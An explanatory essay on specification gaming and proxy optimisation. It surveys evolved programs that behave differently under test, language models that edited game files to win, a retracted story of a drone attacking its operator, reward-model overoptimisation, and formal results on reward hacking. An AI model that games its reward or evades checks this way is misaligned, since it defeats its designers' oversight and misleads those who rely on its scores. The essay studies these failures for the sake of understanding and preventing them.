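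Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. He wanted to stop the organisms from evolving faster replication, because that would obscure the effect he was looking for. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated there. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

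Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random pattern as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Performing certain tasks made the organisms replicate faster, and they now performed those tasks only some of the time. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability *p*, independently in the test and outside it. It escapes deletion with probability 1 − *p* and then benefits with probability *p*, so the chance of both is *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at one in four, when *p* = ½, and zero for a mutant that always performs the task. Ofria finally solved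 the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, which left no separate test for organisms to behave differently in.

Randomising the inputs was enough to stop a similar exploit. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, with the answers changing every generation. Some networks scored very well while ignoring almost all of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network only had to reverse whatever had just earned a reward. Shuffling the order stopped this because alternation was the only regularity those networks could use, whereas Ofria's organisms, even with randomised inputs, could still profit from a test that sampled their behaviour once.

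In work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, which made it appear to hold the object. Krakovna and colleagues suggest more human feedback as a general way to correct a learned reward, but here people judging from the same angle would only repeat the mistake. A second camera or a depth cue in the picture would supply the missing information.

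Similar errors occur without a misleading camera angle. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists three cases from 2018 in which systems played Atari games for a learned reward. In one, the reward model gave credit for shots that barely missed a spider. In another, it gave credit for movements that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but did not.

### What a collection of stories can prove

The aircraft overflow was not an isolated accident. The collections contain cases from different laboratories, decades and algorithms, so it is hard to blame one careless programmer or one bad method. Lehman and colleagues warn that any one loophole looks obvious in hindsight. The carbon model is a good reason to take that warning seriously, because the physicists who built it knew their subject well and were still caught off guard twice.

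Like the aircraft story, the collections don't show how often such failures happen. Thirty reported failures could mean that half of 60 projects went wrong, or 1% of 3,000.

Lehman and colleagues nevertheless write as if the frequency were known. They call creative surprise "routine" and say that a gap between the intended score and the actual one is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people. This is the professional opinion of more than 50 researchers with long experience, so it deserves some weight. But the collection does not establish it, and they propose a survey of how often researchers meet such surprises.

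The collections could make failures seem either more or less common than they are. A call for surprising stories attracts spectacular ones, which makes failures seem more common. But Lehman and colleagues point out that journals expect authors to present the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, so most failures never appear in print. The collections also include only failures that somebody noticed. Krcah noticed the somersaulters because of a nearly tenfold improvement. If an exploit had raised their scores by only 5%, he might have missed it and included those scores in a published average.

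Calculating a rate of gaming requires a fixed set of attempts. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) let language models play a game whose files they could edit, and counted every edit as gaming. OpenAI's o3-mini gamed in 37.1% of cases, DeepSeek's r1 in 27.5% and OpenAI's o1 in 17.5%. These models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it shows how much the results depend on the prompt. o1 edited files 63% of the time with a prompt labelled "creative", but never with the two labelled "blank" and "norm". Its overall figure of 17.5% combines six prompts, some of them meant to encourage gaming, and would have changed with a different mixture, so it does not measure how often o1 cheats in ordinary use.

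### The drone that "killed its operator"

Anecdotes also depend on someone having seen what they describe. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London on 23 and 24 May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a drone sent to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. In the story, as PolitiFact summarises it, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the human when the human refused permission.

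In the second part of the story, quoted in IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*, the drone was retrained to lose points for killing its operator. It then destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

The Society attributed the first part to "one simulated test" in its account of the summit, which Willison (2023) copied on 1 June. By the next day the Society had added a correction. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force had never run the experiment. He also told Vice that it would not need to do so to see that the outcome was plausible.

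His story lacked the details an outsider would need to check it, such as the name of the simulator, the learning algorithm, the scoring rule or a recording. People understandably believed it, because he was a senior officer whose job was testing AI and the story had the same structure as Krcah's experiments: an incomplete score, a repair, and a new exploit that the repair had not covered.

Hamilton may well be right that the outcome is plausible, but the story adds no evidence for it. In a thought experiment the author chooses the ending, whereas a real experiment can surprise the experimenter, as when Krcah expected his second score to produce jumpers and got somersaults. A real version would also have needed a simulator in which the drone could destroy the operator and the tower, and in which destroying them blocked the order to stand down. Many simulators would leave all of this out, and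 in those the drone could not have behaved as in the story, whatever its reward.

Citations for real cases can also point to sources that do not describe them. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists Feldt's 1998 article as the original source for the aircraft overflow, but the article does not mention the overflow.

In 2018 a team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. Two sources agree on this behaviour but explain the endless repetition differently. Lehman and colleagues, whose account comes from the team, attribute it to a bug that kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes it to the points from each jump, which were enough to earn an extra life. A bug would call for fixing the game, but if the extra lives explain the repetition, the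 game worked as designed and the researchers would need to change what they reward.

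## What theory says about optimising a proxy

Probability theory can show how likely a search is to find a fault of a given rarity, and how far a high score can be trusted when the score contains errors, but it cannot supply the failure rate that the collections lack.

### Why a search finds rare faults

Suppose that one candidate program in 100,000 triggers an evaluator fault and gets a perfect score. An engineer who tests 100 random programs has a 0.1% chance of meeting it. A run the size of Feldt's, with 1,000 programs over 200 generations, scores 200,000 candidates. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of them triggers the fault is

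1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86.

Eighty runs of that size would meet even a one-in-ten-million fault about 80% of the time.

The 86% figure assumes independent attempts, but in evolution only the first generation is a random sample. Later programs are altered copies of earlier high scorers, and many are near-duplicates, so 200,000 scores represent far fewer separate attempts. If programs near the fault score badly, the population may never reach it, and the chance is below 86%. The chance is higher if each step towards the fault also raises the score. For example, harder braking reduces overrun, so selection could have pushed Feldt's programs towards the forces at which the calculation overflowed.

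If one random program in 100,000 triggered the fault, a first generation of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including an exploit. Feldt's programs scored nearly perfectly almost at once, so either the fault was much easier to trigger than that or selection led to it quickly.

One lucky program is often enough in an evolutionary run, because most programs may descend from it within a few generations. In a random sample, it would be only one among 200,000.

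### How much of a high score is error

Most errors in a score are smaller and more ordinary than an overflow. Write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is a candidate's true value and *E* is the error. Let both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero, let *V* have variance 1 and *E* variance *s*², and let the two be independent. A candidate scores *u*. The relative probability that its true value is *v* is

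exp(−*v*²/2) × exp(−(*u* − *v*)²/2*s*²).

Collecting the terms in *v* gives another bell curve, with its centre at

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* / (1 + *s*²).

When error and true value have equal variance (*s*² = 1), a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2.

In this model, searching more candidates still gives the designers a better winner, though they also overestimate its value by more. With *s*² = 1, the best of 1,000 random candidates scores about 4.6 on average and has a true value of about 2.3. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4.

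### Errors with heavy tails

This result depends on the bell curve, whose extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose instead that the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for *x* of 1 or more. The table compares the expected true value of candidates above a given score.

| Score of at least | Normal error, *s*² = 1 | Heavy-tailed error |
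|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A score of 20 requires either a very large error or a very large true value. An error of 20 has a probability of 1 in 8,000, while a true value of 18 has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁷⁰, so nearly every candidate with such a score has an ordinary true value and a very large error. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to zero, which is the average without selection.

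Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for any independent error whose tail is regular enough and sufficiently heavier than the tail of the true value. They prove a related result for regularised training, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. By contrast, they show that if the error is independent and its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

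An evaluator fault behaves much like a heavy-tailed error because it usually adds nothing to the score and occasionally adds a lot. But the aircraft score had a ceiling, since the penalty for a landing cannot fall below zero. With a ceiling, the outcome depends on how common genuine perfect scores are relative to faulty ones. If one random program in ten million brakes perfectly and one in 100,000 triggers the fault, about 99% of perfect scores come from the fault.

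It is hard to establish whether real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, trained to score text as a person would. One test used 30,000 random sequences of tokens (word fragments) and another used 16,000 sequences from a language model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, although one was ambiguous, and a targeted search for high-scoring sequences found nothing extreme. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the researchers could measure the reward but not the error in it, and a random sample of 30,000 has only a 26% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sequences.

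Independence is a more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. In their example, the evaluator scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but its error has variance 4 for mediocre ones, whose true value *V* lies between −1 and 1. The tails are light and the proxy is unbiased at every true value. Yet the highest scores go mostly to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, so the expected true value stops growing as selection gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because a candidate at the top of the noisy range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but in either case further selection eventually gains nothing. Such dependence may explain why true scores fall in some experiments with reward models that appear light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalisation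 of the problem that does not require independence.

### Four ways a proxy can break down

Manheim and Garrabrant divide failures under optimisation into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect derived above, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It suggests Bayes' rule as the remedy, which in the normal model means dividing each score by 1 + *s*². This corrects the designers' expectations, but it can change their choice only if the error variance *s*² differs between candidates. For example, a candidate that scores 4 with *s*² = 3 has an expected value of 1, while one that scores 3 with *s*² = 0.5 has an expected value of 2 and is the better choice.

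Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves candidates outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) attributes this to a model that omits factors which dominate after optimisation. The aircraft overflow fits this description, because the recorded force was presumably accurate at ordinary forces and became wrong only at enormous ones. The normal model cannot produce this breakdown, because in it the true value is the same fraction of the score at every level. The breakdown may come with little warning, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats it as harder to anticipate than regression.

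In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality in the training data, but a system rewarded for length produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with their own goal exploits the metric, as the Texarkana contractors did when they taught students the test answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also uses the term for a trained system that actively manipulates its proxy.

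*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's adversarial type is too broad to be useful, and that it depends on agents while the regressional and extremal types are statistical. It also questions whether regression belongs under Goodhart's law. That last objection is persuasive, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapsed under pressure, while in the normal model the relationship holds at every score and more selection always helps.

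### When the recorded reward is wrong

None of these types separates the evaluator from the thing it measures. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, do so explicitly. In their model a system moves between a finite number of states. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function *C* turns it into the observed reward:

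observed reward(*s*) = *C*ₛ(true reward(*s*)).

*C* may leave the reward unchanged in most states. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or overflows a buffer, so that the observed reward is always 1. The paper also counts the boat that circled for points, whose observed reward was high but whose true reward was zero. "Corruption" therefore includes a badly chosen score as well as a broken sensor.

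Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the true reward a system loses compared with one that knows the true rewards. For example, a robot can stand in the shower, where the observed reward is 1, or in the kitchen, where it is 0. Both readings may be accurate, or both may be inverted, so that the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. The robot's observations are identical in either case. If it spends a fraction *p* of its time in the shower, it earns an average of *p* per step if the readings are accurate and 1 − *p* if they are inverted. It could have earned 1 in either case, so whatever *p* is, it loses at least half the available reward in one of them. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, no policy has a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy.

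That assumption is extreme, so they make the problem easier by assuming that the system can never get stuck, can stay wherever it likes, has plenty of high-reward states, and faces only a limited number of corrupt states. Even so, they construct sets of environments in which a system that maximises observed reward has a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it can lose 90% of the reward. A system that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward does just as badly, since it ends up favouring whichever state looks best, and its only evidence about that state's reward is what it observes while there.

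Reward information from other states solves the problem. Suppose that at most *q* states are corrupt. The system can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can read each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* different states, since most of those readings must then be correct. For an airfield with at most one faulty force gauge, three gauges would be enough. This guarantee depends on counting separate sources correctly. Three log entries from the same overflowing function amount to one reading, but engineers who do not know about the fault may count them as three. Everitt and colleagues also analyse quantilisation, which limits optimisation by choosing at random among high-scoring options.

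### When the score omits something

The evaluator can also be perfectly accurate but measure too few things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with *L* attributes that a person cares about. More of each is better, but a resource limit prevents all of them from rising together. The machine optimises a proxy that depends on fewer than *L* attributes.

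Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), quality of engagement (*B*), diversity of content (*C*) and the community's well-being (*D*). Total value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, and the limit is

*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100.

Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is *A* + *B*. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with *A* and *B* at 1 and *C* and *D* at 7:

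| Stage | *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the total value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting point. A designer who checked the real outcome only during the early improvement would have good reason to trust the proxy.

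Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss in true value has no limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce this. Suppose two attributes *x* and *y* have a combined value of −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, and *x* + *y* can be at most 0. At *x* = *y* = 0 the value is −2. A machine that maximises *x* alone lowers *y* by as much as it raises *x*, so at *x* = 3 the value is about −20, and it keeps falling as *x* rises.

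The theorem applies to any optimisation method that eventually maximises the proxy. Real searches often stop long before that. Some omitted attributes also have a natural minimum, such as the condition of an aircraft on a braking run, or don't compete with the proxy for anything. The model also assumes that the proxy measures its own attributes correctly, so it does not describe the overflow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can avoid the loss by changing the proxy along the way. The method requires a machine that reduces an omitted attribute only to increase a proxy attribute. At each check, the person sets the proxy to the attributes that offer the most value per unit of resource, which are *A* and *B* at the start of the example. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worthwhile and the person should stop the system. The machine must also change the world slowly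 enough for the person to react, and the person must be able to judge all four attributes, including those that were too difficult to put in the score.

### Can a proxy be completely safe?

Under the stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a proxy is unhackable if switching from one possible policy to another can never raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

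A few proxies are unhackable, meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true reward. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which makes up for the loss if it skips the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

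The safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy P cleans only the attic, every day, earning a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Policy Q cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day, earning a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. An optimiser that moves from Q to P increases the proxy reward but loses almost half the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Expected reward is a sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for doing so. Outside the two exceptions, some small change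 in behaviour raises the sum for one reward function and lowers it for the other. The result still holds when the system can choose only among policies that are close to the best or close to deterministic.

With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, but they may differ very little from the true reward. In an example from Skalse and colleagues with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, the only possible simplification is to treat one pair of policies as equal. A digital controller has finitely many settings, so the impossibility theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. However, any controller that can run both P and Q can still exploit the cleaning proxy.

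Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is probably too strict for practical use. A proxy counts as hackable if one bad pair of policies exists, even if no search would ever compare them. For example, a policy that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, but they point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often optimisation goes wrong.

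Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In the cleaning example, P is worse than Q but still better than a robot that cleans one room every other day.

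Positive results are possible under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for a repaired reward function earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because the repaired function may still rank some pairs of policies wrongly. The guarantee is weak when the reference policy is poor. If the reference braking controller damages landing gear, the best controller under the repaired function may damage it too.

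### When to stop optimising

If a proxy is useful at first and harmful later, stopping optimisation in time would avoid the harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the geometry of the problem to derive a rule for when to stop. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists of frequencies in a given environment form a solid with flat sides, and any reward function increases most steeply in one fixed direction within it.

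A two-dimensional example shows how optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward. Each point in a field represents a policy. The proxy is how far east the point lies, and the true reward is how far east plus how far north. An optimiser starts in the middle and moves due east, increasing both rewards, until it reaches a fence that runs 3 metres east for every 4 metres south. To keep increasing the proxy, it must follow the fence. Every 5 metres along the fence adds 3 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward.

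Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law by such changes of direction at a boundary. The true reward is certain to rise at first if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90° and the starting policy lies in the interior. It may start to fall whenever the path reaches a new boundary. As steepest ascent continues, the proxy gains less per unit of distance, so the path turns further from the proxy's own direction and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. This makes precise the claim that danger grows with optimisation pressure, although the true reward need not fall at all. It fell in 19.3% of their runs in small artificial environments.

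The stopping rule needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the next stretch of the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the true reward could be up to φ + θ away from it. Once that sum passes 90°, some possible true reward falls. This gives the rule:

stop when (proxy gain per unit of distance) < sin θ × (gain per unit in the proxy's own direction).

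On the map, the true reward points north-east and the proxy east, so θ is 45° and sin θ is about 0.71. Following the fence gains 0.6 per metre, which is below 0.71, and the optimiser should stop where it meets the fence. If the fence ran 4 metres east for every 3 south, the gain would be 0.8 per metre and the optimiser should continue, and the true reward would indeed rise by 1 every 5 metres. (The pseudocode in the article prints the inequality the other way round, but the formal statement is correct.)

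In the tests, the rule prevented the true reward from falling in every run, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. On the map, this loss arises because the optimiser knows only that the true reward lies within 45° of east, so it has to allow for north-east. If the true reward actually pointed south-east, following the first fence would gain 7 every 5 metres, and the rule would forgo all of that gain. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases in which avoiding a fall is essential.

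The stopping rule is also difficult to apply. Estimating how often a policy takes each action in each state can take a lot of computation in a large environment, and the estimates can be noisy. The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. Engineers who have a slow but reliable way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement, can use it to estimate θ. Those who don't know that their force calculation overflows would probably set θ too low. In the worst case, the true reward would then fall as far as it would with no stopping rule.

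## Experiments that measure the proxy and the true objective together

Measuring how far a proxy departs from the true objective requires scoring a system on both. This is rarely possible in ordinary projects, because designers who could compute the true objective would use it as the score. Experimenters therefore choose the true objective themselves. They write one formula for it and another for a proxy that differs in a known way, train a system on the proxy alone, and plot both scores.

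Experiments that measure both the proxy and the true objective include the runs in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can calculate the failure rate, which they can't do from a collection of anecdotes. They can also change one feature of the system, such as its size, keep everything else the same, and see whether the true score falls.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) measures both the proxy and the true objective for nine proxies in four simulators. In the traffic simulator, a learned controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, on a highway with either an on-ramp or a bottleneck. In the pandemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the controller sees test results each day and raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing, which has five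 stages. The glucose simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the controller chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

Some of the proxies give a criterion the wrong weight. Others use a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One measures speed only near the merge, which is too small an area. The table shows how the true reward changed as the controller's neural network grew.

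| Simulator | True objective | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
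| Pandemic | Low economic, health and political cost | Penalises health cost too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Low expected cost to the patient | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

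The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, but that count apparently covers only larger networks. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement looks harmless in the table, but when Pan and colleagues trained a controller on this kind of proxy for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. A proxy that looks safe under one kind of optimisation pressure, such as larger networks, can therefore fail under another, such as longer training.

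### From average speed to a stationary car

The failure on the on-ramp is the easiest to follow. The proxy there replaces commuting time with average speed. Leaving acceleration aside, the two scores for *N* cars with speeds *v*ᵢ and travel times *T*ᵢ are

proxy = (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ) / *N*

true reward = −(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) / *N*,

where the last car is number *n* = *N*. Faster cars arrive sooner, so the two scores seem interchangeable. Take invented figures for 20 cars on a 600-metre stretch, with 19 on the highway and one self-driving car on the ramp.

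| | The ramp car merges | The ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 20 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 19.75 m/s | 22.8 m/s |
| Travel time of the highway cars | 30 s | 25 s |
| Travel time of the ramp car | 40 s | 300 s or more |
| Average travel time | 30.5 s | 38.75 s or more |

Stopping raises the proxy, average speed, by 15% but lengthens the average commute by more than a quarter. The two scores diverge because speed cannot fall below zero, so a stationary car lowers the average by at most 0.75 m/s in this example, however long it waits. Its travel time keeps growing, though, and the average commute gets worse once the ramp car's travel time passes 135 seconds.

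Controllers with small networks learned to merge the self-driving cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck.

Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition: at some level of capability, the controller switches to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. The on-ramp example suggests why the drop is sharp. A car that hesitates and then merges loses time itself and still slows the highway, so it may well score worse than a car that merges promptly or one that never merges. Controllers would then learn either to merge promptly or never to merge, and a trend fitted to small networks would not predict the switch.

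It is harder to say how sudden the switch is. The networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and for this proxy Pan and colleagues list only 23 controllers that they could classify clearly, 7 of them as problematic. With so few points over such a wide range, a fairly gradual change could look like a jump.

They also varied how precisely the controller could act and how much it could observe. In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps lowered the true reward and left the proxy roughly constant. In the pandemic simulator, they gave the controller better information by testing more of the population. The true reward fell slightly, and the proxy again stayed about the same. These results look more like the aircraft score without linear penalties than like the usual picture of gaming. The controllers gained almost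 nothing on the proxy, and nothing in it favoured the behaviour that the designers would have preferred.

### Correlation, and who decides what is true

Checking beforehand that the proxy and the true objective are correlated does not reliably prevent these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each controller, both very early in training and at its highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower after training, but still clearly positive in most of the cases where the true reward fell. It was negative only for the on-ramp proxy with average speed. The check was still useful at the extremes, because very highly correlated pairs caused no problems and negatively correlated ones caused the most.

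Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the glucose simulator, the proxy is a medical measure of risk, and the true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra insulin costs more than it saves if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 units. A richer patient might be willing to pay that much for the lower risk, and by that patient's objective the proxy would have worked in the same experiment.

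In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The strategy counts as a failure because early restrictions could provoke public unrest, but many epidemiologists would probably call it good policy.

### A program that changes what it sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which the measurement goes wrong. A gridworld is a small board on which a program moves one square at a time. In the tomato-watering world, the program waters a plant by stepping on it, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. On one square, a bucket covers the program's head and makes every plant look watered. A second score, hidden from the program,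 counts the plants that really are watered.

In a 100-step episode, a plant that starts wet stays wet for about 31 steps on average if nobody waters it again. A program that spends the whole episode under the bucket gets credit for a wet plant on all 100 steps.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket and got a high observed reward but a poor hidden score.

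The experiment may seem unfair, since the program cannot tell a bucket from a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. Leike and colleagues accept that the algorithms have this limitation and don't blame them for it. The experiment is best read as a working example of the corrupted rewards that Everitt and colleagues analysed, where more training does not help.

Language models produced less clear results in the same worlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) described the boards to the models in text, without mentioning goals or rewards. In tomato watering, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed score and 3.4 on the hidden one, while one of the Qwen3 models got 5.0 on both. Çağatan and Zhao consider GPT-5-mini's gap consistent with use of the bucket. But they put the highest possible observed score at about 55, so GPT-5-mini cannot have spent most of its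 time on the bucket, and a model that knows nothing about tomatoes may step on it by chance.

A program can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a world used to test whether programs avoid being switched off, another Qwen3 model scored well because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect. Researchers also use these worlds to test remedies, as in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026).

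### How a learned score wears out

Developers of language models often use a reward model's output as the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimizing against this kind of proxy affects the true objective. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" score instead. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest.

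The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. The other method in the study, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself. For both, the amount of optimisation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* = √KL, the average gold score followed

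*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets how soon it reverses. Both differ between proxies and methods.

The best-of-*n* curve has slope α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

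| Answers to choose from | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. Beyond 1,400 answers, extra computation makes the chosen answer worse, while its proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then tested it up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a close fit to old data. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula less strictly, and it is probably wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores remained useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance.

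One of their examples shows a limit of the method. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a much higher proxy score, but its gold score fell to −0.34, as one would expect from over-optimisation. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold model is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold labels and what people want.

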